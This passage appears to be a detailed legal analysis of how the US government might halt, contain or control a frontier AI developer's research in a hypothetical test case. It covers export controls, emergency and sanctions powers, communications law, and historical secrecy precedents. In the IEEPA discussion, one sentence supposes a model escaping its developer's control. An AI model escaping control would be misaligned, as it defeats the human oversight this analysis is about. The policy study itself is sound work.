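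The rule would clearly support an order to keep the models from Chinese military intelligence, but it is much harder to see how it supports barring a Canadian lawyer from using them. The government can point to the word "diversion" in the rule, because a harmless customer might pass the item on and a company that cannot check nationality cannot easily rule this out. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for the fear of foreign military intelligence, but it found no precedent for using that fear to justify a requirement covering every foreign person worldwide. The phrase "specific exports" also fits poorly with an order that covered all exports.

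The letter's other basis was section 4817 of Title 50, the part of the Export Control Reform Act on emerging technologies. The text reproduced by FindLaw expressly lets Commerce impose a temporary control by telling a single company that it needs an export licence. But the section applies only to technologies that the government has already identified through a process involving several agencies and a period of public notice and comment.

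On June 18, two House members from each party asked Lutnick in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026) whether Commerce had followed that process and, if not, what authority allowed it to skip the process. Kessler's later testimony doesn't settle the matter. BIS may not need other agencies' approval to send a letter under the military-intelligence rule, but section 4817 separately requires those agencies to help identify the technology first. If they did not do so, the order rested on the military-intelligence rule alone.

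When Commerce relies on section 4817, it also cannot control anything that American sanctions law exempts, including "informational materials" such as publications. The Harvard Law Review describes this exemption as a limit that the export regulations lack, which may be true of the regulations in general but not of controls imposed under section 4817. No court has decided whether an AI model or its answers count as informational materials.

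### The exception for published software

The regulations do not cover software that has become available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The Harvard Law Review considers this a plausible defence for Anthropic, which had offered Fable to hundreds of millions of people. The defence seems weak because Anthropic sold access but kept the weights, so customers could pass on the model's answers but not the model itself. The defence is even weaker for Mythos, which only selected organisations could use.

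If answering prompts releases a model, Anthropic had already released Fable to the general public three days before the letter arrived. To defeat the defence, Commerce would have to argue that access reveals enough of the model to count as an export but not enough to count as publication. A court could accept both points, because publication also requires that people be free to pass the item on.

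### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

No court ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose startup that makes AI tools for lawyers and has employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on June 23. It claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it called integral to its platform (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026). It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Act and asked the judge to cancel the order. It also signalled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026), and said that each day without Fable was eroding its ability to survive, according to TechSpot.

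Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), one of its lawyers said the dispute was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The government withdrew the order one week after Legion filed. A brief holding order in the test case might likewise end before a judge could decide whether it was lawful. That would help a government that needed a few days, but it would leave a wrongly targeted company with little remedy.

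### Keeping the weights in place

Export controls are best suited to Order C, which would keep the weights where they are. Commerce could send the developer a letter requiring a licence before the weights, or the source code used to train and run the model, left the country or reached a foreign person. Copying the weights to the foreign site is a transmission abroad in the ordinary sense, so officials would not need the disputed theory about prompts.

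Officials would still need a legal ground. The military-intelligence rule concerns help with developing, producing or maintaining weapons and other military items. Officials could show that link more easily for a model that can break into computer networks than for one known mainly for AI research. They could argue that a foreign military would use an automated researcher to build better weapons software, but they would need evidence of that particular risk in addition to the warning.

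Hoefer distinguishes two ways to decide whether a model is dangerous enough to control. A government can ask whether the model has a sensitive ability at all, or whether it gives adversaries something they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic's defence in June relied on the second approach, since other models could find the same vulnerabilities. The developer in the test case would have a harder time using that defence, because no rival has reported a model that does as much of its own research.

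Even a valid letter would leave gaps. Order C forbids copying the weights to any other site or firm, but export controls do not prevent the developer from copying them between its two American sites. They also would not stop it from giving the weights to another American company, as long as no foreign person received them. Thieves could then steal a copy from the second site or the other company.

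The regulations also do not treat storing technology abroad as an export if the company encrypts it end to end to a set standard and does not store it in any of the listed embargoed countries. The developer could so keep an encrypted copy of the weights at its foreign site, although it would need a licence to give foreign staff the means to decrypt it. A government that wanted to keep the weights in one building would need another power as well.

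Commerce could prepare part of this in advance. Mayer Brown suggests using a temporary control category, 0Y521, to publish the technical features that make a model a concern. BIS could also use it to describe models capable of automating AI research, so that developers would know before the warning when they would need a licence. This would be less arbitrary than a private letter, but it would still control only exports.

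### Why a letter would not stop the research

The June order became a worldwide shutdown because Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign. In the test case, the developer's only users are its own staff, whose nationality it can find out. It could therefore comply within a day or so by removing foreign employees' access, while citizens and permanent residents continued the training run and the internal use that order B is meant to halt.

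Losing foreign staff might slow the work considerably at first. Rozenshtein warns that barring them could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worries the government, and in the test case these might include safety staff. But a restriction on staff would slow a developer less if it had automated more of its research, and here the model does most of it.

The restriction might not apply to all the foreign staff. Engineers who handle the weights or source code receive technology, but those who only assign the model research tasks and read the results are in much the same position as Fable customers, so the argument about prompts also applies to them. The results themselves might count as controlled technology if they explained how to develop a controlled item, but Commerce would have to identify that item.

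Commerce could not solve this by writing a broader letter. June's order covered "in-country" transfers, but the regulations define these as changes of user or use within a foreign country, which excludes transfers within the United States. The Act's policy section (official text on govinfo) allows officials to use the Act's powers only to further the objectives it lists. The objective for emerging technologies is to regulate their release to foreign persons, so an order to stop Americans from doing research in the United States would be very hard to justify.

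Officials might instead use export controls as a bargaining tool. In June Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to settle quickly, because it had lost its newest product weeks after filing for a stock-market listing, with a valuation above $900 billion. Restricting an unreleased model would not reduce a developer's sales, so Commerce could threaten the developer's public models and offer to drop the threat if the developer paused its research. This might work within days. But if the letter cited the risk of foreign diversion when officials really wanted to halt domestic research, a court could see the stated reason as a pretext.

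Export controls would be of little help with the remaining orders. A licence application would give Commerce some of the information sought in order A, but a developer that exported nothing would have no reason to apply. Commerce could not use a licence requirement to take the company's chips for order D. It would also struggle to keep research methods secret under order E, because unclassified technology falls outside the regulations once a company publishes it. For order F, a licence requirement could keep new weights and code from reaching the foreign site, but the 50,000 chips there could keep running any model they already had.

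## Declared national emergencies, sanctions and communications powers

A president who wanted more power than an export-control letter gives could declare a national emergency. The declaration only activates powers in other statutes. The most important of these statutes is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of most American sanctions, which lets a president freeze property and forbid transactions that have a foreign connection. Section 606 of the Communications Act lets a president close radio stations and, in wartime, wire networks.

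### Declaring an emergency

The *National Emergencies Act* (1976) sets the procedure for declaring a national emergency. The president issues a proclamation, sends it to Congress immediately and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Officials cannot use any emergency power until the president names the statute that grants it, either in the proclamation or in an executive order. The Act requires no hearing, waiting period or vote beforehand, so a president could complete all of these steps on the day of the warning.

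An emergency ends on its anniversary unless the president gives notice in the preceding ninety days that it will continue. Renewal is usually routine. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, a list compiled in June 2026, shows that the emergency declared over Iran in November 1979 was still in force. But presidents sometimes give notice late, and the list records that a later Iran emergency technically lapsed for two months in 2018 as a result.

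### Why Congress rarely ends one

Congress can end an emergency by passing a joint resolution, but the president can veto it, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. The original Act let Congress use a concurrent resolution, which needs no presidential signature. Congress switched to joint resolutions in 1985, after the Supreme Court ruled that such concurrent resolutions could not bind the executive.

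The Act provides a fast track for resolutions to end an emergency, but it can take 36 days. A committee has fifteen days to report a resolution and the full chamber then has three days to vote, after which the other chamber follows the same timetable. A two-week halt could therefore be over before even the first chamber had to vote. The Act also requires each chamber to meet every six months to consider ending the emergency. In practice, the chambers treat this as permission to vote if someone introduces a resolution, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act*, a guide to these procedures.

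President Trump's emergency over fentanyl from Canada, which he used to impose tariffs, shows how hard it is to win such a vote. The Senate voted 50–46 in 2025 to end it, but the House had already blocked all such challenges for months, according to *Senate votes to block tariffs on Canada* from Senator Kaine's office. The House voted 219–211 to end the emergency in February 2026, which PBS News' *House rebukes Trump's tariffs on Canada, passes SAVE Act* (2026) called a rare but largely symbolic rebuke. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The House Votes to Rein In Trump's Canada Tariffs* treated the vote as an example of why Congress struggles to constrain presidents. Neither chamber came close to the two-thirds needed to override a veto. A court ruling struck down the tariffs nine days after the House vote.

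### Whether a foreseen danger is an emergency

The National Emergencies Act does not define "emergency". The developer in the test case could argue that the word means something sudden, and that AI research automation is neither sudden nor a surprise, because the government had marked the dangerous level in advance and companies had published their progress towards it for months. The developer could add that emergency powers exist for events that leave Congress no time to act, and that Congress had time in this case. In the tariff case, three Supreme Court justices repeated a 1952 warning by Justice Robert Jackson that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies".

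The government could answer that people can foresee a danger without knowing when it will arrive. People who live on a flood plain expect a flood eventually, but a rising river is still an emergency. A research programme that had been speeding up gradually might also leave the government only weeks to act once it passed a certain pace.

Past practice strongly favours the government. Between 1983 and 2001, presidents declared several emergencies just to keep export-control rules in force after Congress let the underlying statute lapse on publicly known dates. Trump renewed the last of those emergencies in August 2025. He also declared one over trade deficits that he described as "large and persistent" and, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Declares a National Emergency* (2026), another in August 2026 to protect the country's bulk-power system. A lawsuit claiming that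 the warning was not an emergency would therefore probably be weaker than one claiming that the president had misused the statute he invoked.

### The foreign threat and the foreign interest

Presidents use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act far more than any other emergency law. It was the sole or main statute in 65 of the first 71 emergencies declared under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, according to the Institute for Law & AI memorandum *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. The statute, which appears in the U.S. Code as *International Emergency Economic Powers*, requires an order to meet two separate conditions concerning foreign involvement.

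The threat must be "unusual and extraordinary" and must endanger national security, foreign policy or the economy. Its source must lie "in whole or substantial part outside the United States". The president can use the powers only against the threat named in the declaration, and must immediately report to Congress why that threat meets these conditions.

The warning fits this condition poorly. If officials fear that a model in an American data centre will escape its developer's control, the source of the threat is in the United States. They could instead cite foreign spies who might steal the weights, or a foreign rival whose progress is pushing the American company to hurry. Theft is the better argument, but it supports order C, which keeps the weights in place, more directly than order B, the halt. To justify a halt, officials would also have to argue that not training a stronger model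 is the surest way to prevent its theft.

The other condition is that a foreign country or foreign national must have "any interest" in the property. When both conditions are met, the president may investigate, regulate, compel or prohibit almost any dealing with the property, including its "use" and "transfer". These powers can cover property that an American organisation holds. In 2002 a federal appeals court refused to lift a Treasury freeze on Global Relief Foundation, a charity incorporated in Illinois, because the foreigners it existed to help had a beneficial interest in its money. However, the charity worked largely abroad, and the government suspected it of supporting terrorism.

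When both conditions are met, the Act is much more forceful than the Defense Production Act. It lets the president demand sworn reports and company records about foreign-linked property or transactions, which would help with part of order A. The civil penalty is $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, so a $1 billion chip purchase that violated an order could bring a $2 billion penalty. An individual who wilfully disobeys can go to prison for up to twenty years.

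### Freezing property and taking it

Under blocking, the usual sanction, owners keep title to their property but cannot use, sell or move it without a government licence. The Act also allows the president to block property during an investigation, which would help a government that needs time to check a warning.

Confiscation transfers ownership to the government or to someone the president chooses. The Act permits it only when the United States is fighting a war or has been attacked by a foreign country or foreign nationals. Even then, it covers only the property of foreigners who planned, authorised, aided or took part in the war or attack. The president therefore could not use this power to confiscate an American developer's chips, however serious the warning.

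Congress added a narrower power aimed at cyber-espionage, codified in section 1708 of the U.S. Code's sanctions provisions. The president may freeze the American assets of foreign persons who knowingly steal valuable American technology through cyberspace or benefit from such theft. If hackers took the developer's weights, the president could sanction the hackers and a foreign company that ran the stolen model. Sanctions would not get the weights back, and the power gives the government no control over the developer before a theft.

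### The exemption for information

The Act bars the president from regulating or prohibiting, even indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials" in any format. Its examples include publications, films, photographs, compact disks and news feeds. This exemption is a problem for order C because weights are a file of numbers, and copying them abroad transfers information in the everyday sense.

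The government could reply that people read, watch or listen to everything on the list. Weights tell a computer what to do and humans cannot read them, according to the memorandum's discussion of free speech. That distinction would also help the government here, although the list includes compact disks, which can hold ordinary software. The exemption also leaves out some exports that were already controlled to stop the spread of weapons or to combat terrorism. Whether the exemption covers weights is uncertain, according to the memorandum, so a president who relied on this Act alone to keep them in the country would take a risk that an ordinary export-licensing rule might avoid.

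The exemption is a more serious obstacle to order E, the ban on publishing research methods. The Act lists publications among the exempt materials, and a paper explaining how to automate AI research is a publication.

### What the tariff ruling changed

In February 2026 the Supreme Court considered the limits of a president's powers under the Act. Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then imposed tariffs on imports from nearly every country. The Act doesn't mention tariffs, so the government relied on its power to "regulate" importation.

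In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 that the Act does not authorise tariffs. The majority read "regulate" as the power to control something by rules, which does not include taxing it. It noted that the government could not name any other statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. The clause also contains eight other verbs, which would be "wasted ink" if "regulate" were as broad as the government claimed. The Court declined to define the outer limits of the power.

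Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which a president who claims a power of vast economic or political importance must show that Congress clearly granted it. They rejected the government's argument that emergency statutes should be exempt. Three other justices in the majority thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough, so this part of the opinion lacked a majority.

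*Trade Regulation by Emergency* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) called the holding narrow but significant. The ruling leaves the government with a stronger case for an order to stop research than it had for tariffs, because the Act does contain the words "prohibit" and "use", and a halt prohibits a use. A temporary order against one company is also far smaller than a tax on all of the country's imports.

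The parts of the ruling that all six justices joined could still help the developer. The justices described the Act's verbs as tools for "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce", and a company doing internal research is neither. They also treated the fact that no president had previously found a tariff power in the Act as strong evidence that it wasn't there. The developer could make the same argument if no president had previously used the Act to stop an American company's internal research. On balance, the ruling seems to leave ordinary freezes alone while making it riskier to use a thin foreign connection to justify domestic control.

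### Orders on technology suppliers and cloud customers

Two existing programmes under the Act come closest to regulating AI computing. In May 2019, Trump's Executive Order 13873 declared an emergency over foreign adversaries' exploitation of information technology. It lets the Commerce Department forbid Americans to buy, install or use technology from suppliers under an adversary's control or jurisdiction, if the transaction creates an unacceptable risk. The department used it in 2024 to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States. Presidents renewed the emergency every year through at least 2025.

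This programme does restrict what an American company can do inside the United States. If the developer had installed Chinese networking equipment, Commerce could order it to stop using that equipment, which might interrupt the training run while engineers replaced it. But the programme addresses risky suppliers, so Commerce would have no reason to use it against a data centre with American-designed chips made in Taiwan, whatever the model was doing.

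The other programme concerns foreigners who rent American computing power. In January 2021 Trump ordered Commerce to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities. Biden's 2023 order on AI added a duty to report certain foreign training runs. Both orders relied on an emergency over malicious cyber activity that Obama had declared in 2015. On January 29, 2024, Commerce proposed a rule that, according to the memorandum, would have required cloud companies to tell it whenever a foreign customer's dealings with them might result in a powerful model suited to cyberattacks.

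Commerce had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The revocation removed the instruction to collect the training reports but left Trump's 2021 order on identity checks in place. Cloud companies would have no duty to file these reports unless Commerce finalized the rule. Even then, the rule would not cover the test case, because an American company training its own model on its own chips is not a foreign customer. The rule could still help the government see whether a foreign developer was renting American chips to do the same kind of research.

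### Closing stations, devices and wires

Section 606 doesn't require a foreign interest, which makes it tempting to use in a purely domestic case. It grants different powers over radio and wire communications, and the text on govinfo sets a different trigger for each.

The president may close a radio station, remove its equipment, or let a government department use the station in return for compensation. The president must first proclaim that there is a war, a threat of war, a public peril or disaster, or another national emergency, or else be acting to preserve American neutrality. In either case, the president must consider the action necessary for national security or defence. The same power covers any device that can emit electromagnetic radiation between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz and is "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles".

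The president can use the section's powers over wire facilities only during a state or threat of war involving the United States. An emergency without a threat of war allows only the radio powers. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) describes the powers more broadly than the text does, treating them all, including control of wire networks, as available in wartime or a national emergency. The distinction dates from January 1942, when Congress added wire facilities. A U.S. Congress report on that legislation explained that the president's First World War authority over wire systems had expired.

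The memorandum suggests that "device" could arguably include most of the computers, servers and data centres used for AI. Computer chips give off weak radio waves, often within the listed frequencies. But the device must also be usable as a navigational aid more than five miles away, and a shielded building full of chips is very poorly suited to that. Congress added this language in 1951 to deal with equipment that could help an enemy navigate, such as a transmitter that guides bombers to a city. Closing the data centre's own radio links would be lawful in an emergency but would not stop the chips from computing.

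A data centre fits the wire provision somewhat better. The U.S. Congress' *Communications Act of 1934* (1934) defined wire communication as sending signals of all kinds by cable between two points, together with all the facilities and services "incidental to such transmission". Data centres send and receive signals by cable, and the government could argue that the chips in a training run do too when they exchange results. But that reading would cover every networked computer in the country, and the main purpose of a training run is to calculate rather than communicate. A court would more readily accept an order to close the cables connecting the site to the outside world. That would help with order C, because nobody could copy the weights out over the network, but training could continue inside the building. The president would also still need at least a threat of war to use the provision.

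The memorandum's claim that no president has ever used the radio power appears to be wrong. The notes to the statute list an order on the use and control of radio stations dated December 10, 1941, three days after Pearl Harbor. An early Justice Department opinion also concluded that the president could take over stations or control what they transmitted. But these precedents all concern communications, and none supports switching off a computer because of what it is calculating. A company that disobeys can be fined at most $5,000.

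### A developer with no foreign ties

Suppose first that the developer in the test case had no foreign site and only American owners, lenders, customers and suppliers. The president could declare an emergency, but the International Emergency Economic Powers Act would not authorise order B, C or D. This would be true even if foreign spies wanted the weights, because a foreign threat to property does not create a foreign interest in it. Under section 606, the president could at most close radio links, or outside cables if war threatened.

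*AI Foundation Models and National Security* (Massey, 2025) describes a similar gap for open-source software. Developers can share it without any transaction, so restrictions on foreign investment don't apply. The same gap exists for internal use, which also involves no transaction.

### A developer with foreign investors, customers or suppliers

Few large AI companies are that isolated, and the developer in the test case already has a site abroad. So the legal question is whether a foreigner has an interest in the particular thing the government wants to control.

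Foreign shareholders are a weak basis for order B because they own shares in the company, while the company itself owns the chips. The government could argue that "any interest" includes an indirect one, but that would bring nearly every large listed American company within the Act, because some foreigner holds its shares. In practice, Treasury automatically treats a company as blocked only when sanctioned persons own at least half of it. A court wary of unlimited presidential power after the tariff ruling would have good reason to reject a theory based on a small foreign stake.

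If a foreign bank had financed the chips and held them as security for the loan, it would have a legal interest in them. The president could then argue that the Act's wording allows an order prohibiting their use, which would stop both the training run and the existing model. The same argument would apply to chips leased from a foreign owner. This is probably the best route to order B under the Act, but it depends on how the developer financed its hardware. The developer could try to avoid the order by repaying the loan, unless the president had already blocked the transaction. Officials would also still need to show a foreign threat that the halt would address.

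The government could restrict the company's sales to foreign customers, which would give it much the same bargaining leverage as export licensing. It could also slow the company's growth by blocking foreign suppliers from delivering new chips. But a supplier would normally have no property interest in installed chips that the company had fully paid for, so an order could not reach them on that basis.

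Order C is easier to justify under the Act when the proposed recipient is foreign, because sending the weights would give a foreigner an interest in a copy, though the dispute over informational materials would still apply. A transfer between the two American sites would be outside the Act unless a foreigner already had rights in the model, perhaps through a joint research contract.

Order D is the hardest to justify under the Act, even for a company with many foreign ties. The government might argue that its power to "direct and compel" the use of property in which a foreigner has an interest lets it make the developer lend its chips for safety tests. But Congress dealt separately with taking property for government benefit, and limited that power to hostilities and to foreigners involved in them. The Act is almost the reverse of the Defense Production Act, which gives the government a fairly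 good claim to use the chips and a poor one to leave them idle. A president could combine the two, freezing some foreign-financed chips and reserving others for government tests, but each order would need its own legal basis.

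## Government control of private research through secrecy and wartime direction

The powers described so far restrict a company's products, exports, property or communications. A government controls research itself when it tells people what they may investigate, or what they may reveal about their findings, even if they sell and export nothing. Order E would do this by keeping the developer's research methods unpublished, and so would order B if officials want to stop the experiments rather than use the chips.

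American officials have controlled private research several times since 1940, and they usually needed some leverage over the researchers, often funding or a patent application. In nuclear physics, they used control of materials and the threat of prosecution. Without such leverage, they had to rely on the researchers' consent.

### Wartime contracts and withheld papers

German scientists discovered nuclear fission in late 1938, and physicists elsewhere soon saw that it might make a bomb possible. Many of them resisted secrecy at first. But in April 1940, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), American scientists agreed among themselves not to publish papers that might help Germany, though no law required this. Researchers at the University of California discovered plutonium that December and wrote to the *Physical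 Review* about it, but the details did not appear until after the war, according to a book review in Inference (2021).

The government controlled research through funding. President Roosevelt created the Office of Scientific Research and Development by executive order in 1941, and it signed more than two thousand contracts with universities and companies, worth roughly half a billion dollars. Most scientists worked in civilian laboratories and accepted secrecy as a condition of the contract. The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, also required its staff to assign their inventions to the government. Officials had little need to compel anyone, because most of these scientists wanted to help win the war.

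The voluntary silence drew attention to the research. In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist, noticed from American and British journals that the leading nuclear physicists had stopped publishing. He inferred that the Americans had made the subject secret and wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet bomb programme. A sudden silence from an AI developer could alert rivals in the same way, although leading developers already publish so little about their methods that rivals might not notice a change.

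### Nuclear information that is secret from the start

Congress made the wartime controls permanent in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act gave a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, a monopoly over fissionable material such as plutonium. It also created a category called Restricted Data for all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power. This information is "born classified", meaning that it is secret from the moment it exists until the government releases it. Other defence information becomes classified only when an official decides to classify it.

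The first draft of the bill that became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 would have let scientists share basic research freely. A Senate committee dropped that protection after reports of Soviet spying in early 1946. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies into nuclear power but kept essentially the same definition of Restricted Data, the legal category for controlled nuclear information. Under that Act, someone who disclosed such data intending to injure the United States could face life imprisonment or death, and the government could ask a judge to block a disclosure before it happened.

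Neither Act stated whether Restricted Data included ideas that private researchers developed without government help. In 1947 the attorney general thought Congress had probably meant to include them, but suggested adding words to remove any doubt. Congress never added the words. During the 1950s the Commission avoided the question by making companies accept its security rules in contracts or in permits for access to government data.

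That became harder in 1960, when American companies wanted to develop the gas centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium. A centrifuge plant could be small and easy to hide, so the Commission feared that the technology would spread nuclear weapons. It drafted a regulation, Part 26, that expressly covered private research. In 1965 Wayne Barrett, a Justice Department lawyer, doubted that the Act authorised it, because he would have expected Congress to spell out such a drastic power. The next year the department accepted a version without criminal penalties, but the New York City Bar Association still called the statutory basis "fragile" and the regulation unconstitutional.

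The Commission's staff also struggled to define what the regulation covered. Broad categories were too vague to support criminal penalties, while precise ones missed some dangerous information. The Commission shelved the regulation in 1969. Anyone drafting a similar rule for AI research would face the same difficulty, and it would probably be worse, because a method that speeds up AI research may look much like ordinary software engineering.

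The government has still asserted the power in some cases. In 1979 it persuaded a judge to block a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb for several months, and it classified privately generated nuclear information as recently as 2001, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

### A private company told to stop

The closest precedent for order B is a dispute over laser fusion, which uses lasers to compress and heat fuel pellets until their atoms fuse. In the late 1960s Keith Brueckner, a physicist who had consulted on nuclear weapons, began working on it with KMS Industries, a Michigan company. According to Scienceline's *The twisted tale of laser fusion* (2015), Brueckner told the government about the work in October 1969, and officials ordered him and the company's founder, Keeve Siegel, to suspend it immediately. When they persisted, officials threatened Brueckner with jail.

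Brueckner later remembered the Commission as strict but reasonable. He told the historian Alex Wellerstein that it had delayed KMS by only a few months, but Wellerstein noted that letters from the time suggest a more hostile relationship (*Interview of Keith Brueckner*, 2008). KMS resumed work under a "no-fund contract", in which the government paid nothing and the company accepted the government's secrecy rules. By May 1971 KMS seemed content with this arrangement, according to an Atomic Energy Commission paper (1971).

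Here the government stopped a private company's research before there was a product or an accident, but it had unusually strong leverage. The design resembled that of the hydrogen bomb, so the Commission could point to the Restricted Data provisions and their penalties. Officials also suspected Brueckner of using secrets he had learned as a government contractor. The government would find it much harder to threaten an AI developer whose staff had never seen classified information.

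The Commission could also act before a weapon existed. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Lasers and Their Applications* (1970), an internal bulletin, classified any laser that could release more than a set amount of energy within ten nanoseconds. Even a study showing that a new design could reach that level was secret. A government could define a similar threshold for AI research automation, perhaps by how much a model speeds up research, but it would need a statute to give the threshold legal force, as the Commission had.

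### Secrecy orders on patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers every field of technology, but it applies only when there is a patent application. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2026), if the head of an interested agency believes that publishing an invention would harm national security, the patent office must issue a secrecy order, withhold the patent and keep the application secret. The inventor may not disclose the invention while the order lasts. Agencies normally have to renew an order every year, but the national emergency President Truman declared in December 1950 suspended that requirement for orders issued during the emergency, until Congress ended the suspension in 1979.

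According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, 6,471 secrecy orders were in effect at the end of fiscal 2024. The government imposed 356 that year, up from 125 the year before, and the Navy and Air Force requested 281 of the new orders. *Your patent sucks*, a video about these orders, gives a total of 6,543 for fiscal 2025, with only 18 orders on private inventors that year. Most orders cover inventions the government helped develop (Federation of American Scientists, 2016).

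An inventor can claim compensation for the damage a secrecy order causes, and for any government use of the invention, once the patent office finds it patentable. The House committee called this right "more illusory than real". The Defense Department had received only 29 claims since 1945. It had denied ten and settled eight, five of them only after the inventor sued. Defence agencies also argued that an order did no damage if the government was the only possible buyer and did not use the invention. An AI developer would have similar trouble pricing a research method it had never sold.

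A developer can avoid the Act by not applying for a patent. Bobby Inman, then director of the National Security Agency (NSA), admitted in 1978 that an inventor who had chosen to publish in a journal would have faced no secrecy order. AI companies can protect their training methods as trade secrets instead of patenting them. Even a valid order would restrict only disclosure, so the developer could keep using the method inside the company.

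### The dispute over academic cryptography

Cryptography in the 1970s resembles the test case more closely than nuclear physics does. University researchers had begun inventing strong codes, which required mathematics and computers but no rare material. The NSA, which makes and breaks codes for the American government, feared that the researchers' papers would help foreign governments protect their own messages or attack American ones.

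In April 1977 two NSA officials told the National Science Foundation, which paid for much of the research in cryptography, that a presidential directive gave their agency control over it. The foundation's staff replied that they had already checked and found no such directive covering research. The officials said they "would have to get a law passed". That July an NSA employee warned an engineering society that its members might break export law by discussing their work. A Senate committee later found that the employee had acted alone.

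The NSA had more immediate success with patents. In 1978 it obtained a secrecy order on a cipher device by George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee. But the material had already appeared in print, and the agency backed down after press coverage. Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, blamed a bureaucratic error. In August 1980 the National Science Foundation told Leonard Adleman, a leading cryptographer, that it would not fund parts of his proposal because the NSA wanted to pay for them. Adleman said he would not take the NSA's money because he feared it might try to classify his work.

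Inman told the journal *Science* that the government had no power beyond patent and export laws to classify such research on campuses or in companies. He wanted authority like the Atomic Energy Commission's. The House Committee on Government Operations also found "no law, policy or regulation" that supported the agency's claims over public cryptography.

The two sides eventually settled on voluntary review. In 1981, a group of academics and officials recommended that authors send papers to the NSA before publication so that the agency could ask for changes. Authors could refuse. The arrangement gave officials early notice, but open academic cryptography continued to grow and now underlies much of internet security.

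### Research pauses in biology

Biologists have stopped experiments without a government order. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists worldwide to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried, for example, about giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. Researchers appear to have complied until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar, California, replaced the pause with safety rules.

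The National Institutes of Health made those rules a condition of its grants in 1976. Companies working without federal grants did not have to follow them, though many promised to. In 1977 Congress considered bills that would have covered everyone, but passed none. That same year, after a temporary moratorium on riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, adopted an ordinance that also applied to private laboratories. The ordinance relied on the city's ordinary power to protect public health, which is easier to justify using for microbes that might infect the neighbours than for a model running in a data centre.

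In October 2014 the White House paused new federal funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to people. It could only ask privately funded researchers to stop. The pause lasted until December 2017, when a review process for new projects replaced it. President Trump ordered another suspension of federal funding for dangerous pathogen research in May 2025, and told officials to propose legislation if they lacked the authority to control work done without federal money. The White House was therefore unsure whether it could stop a private laboratory from doing research that could start a pandemic.

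These pauses covered a short list of experiments, and most of the researchers relied on the same few funders and journals. The 1974 pause also came before an industry had formed around the technology. An AI developer racing its competitors would give up much more by stopping.

### What hold the government has over an AI developer

Suppose the developer in the test case takes no federal grants and files no patents. The government could still have some financial influence if it were a large customer, but a company may risk that business, as Anthropic did when it refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026. Chips also don't give the government the control that fissionable material did, because companies can own chips privately and run them in the United States without a federal licence.

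Nuclear law might apply to a small part of the developer's work. If the model produced a workable nuclear weapon design, the Atomic Energy Act would probably treat the design as Restricted Data even though no official had supplied it. Officials might argue that weights capable of reproducing the design were restricted too. If that argument succeeded, it would help with order C, because the company could not lawfully give the weights to people without clearance. But the argument is untested, and it would not cover the methods of automated AI research.

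Ordinary classification would not help much either. President Carter's 1978 classification order barred officials from classifying private research done without access to classified information, unless the government acquired an ownership interest in it. President Obama's 2009 order covered only information that the government owned, produced or controlled. Officials could classify their own analysis of the reports received under order A, but this would not stop the company from publishing the methods it had invented.

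The government would therefore have to rely mostly on the developer's agreement for order E. It could offer a no-fund contract like the one KMS accepted, which let officials review the company's papers. In return, the developer might receive classified warnings about foreign spies. It would have reason to accept, since it already hides its best methods from competitors. The Commission's lawyers saw the weakness of such contracts in 1967, when they called it "very unorthodox" to govern private researchers by negotiation. A company can reject the terms, and the contract does not bind anyone else who discovers the same method.

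Staff who leave are another problem because knowledge, as Wellerstein told Scienceline, "walks around with people." Confidentiality agreements would restrain some former employees, but enforcing them is normally up to the company.

Order B has even less support. None of these precedents gives officials a general power to stop private research they consider dangerous. Secrecy can sometimes halt research indirectly, because scientists without clearance may be unable to read their own results. In the test case, though, a small cleared staff might be enough to supervise the model.

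### Whether secrecy only concentrates research

One objection to order E is that secrecy changes who does the research without reducing how much of it happens. The history of laser fusion partly supports this. While KMS waited for permission, the government's Livermore laboratory already had a secret programme, which the physicist John Nuckolls had begun in 1960. Livermore's scientists published the landmark paper on the subject in 1972, after the Commission had relaxed its rules, and KMS lost much of its advantage. But the 1971 Commission paper records another researcher's complaint that classification had curtailed some of the work he wanted to do.

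Uranium enrichment followed a similar course. By 1964 the Commission's contractors had moved so far ahead on centrifuges that its staff proposed cutting off private companies' access to government data. Physics Today reported in 1973 that heavy classification and direct control had kept enrichment in government hands. It also cited the cost of the three existing plants, about $2 billion. Few companies could have afforded to compete even without secrecy.

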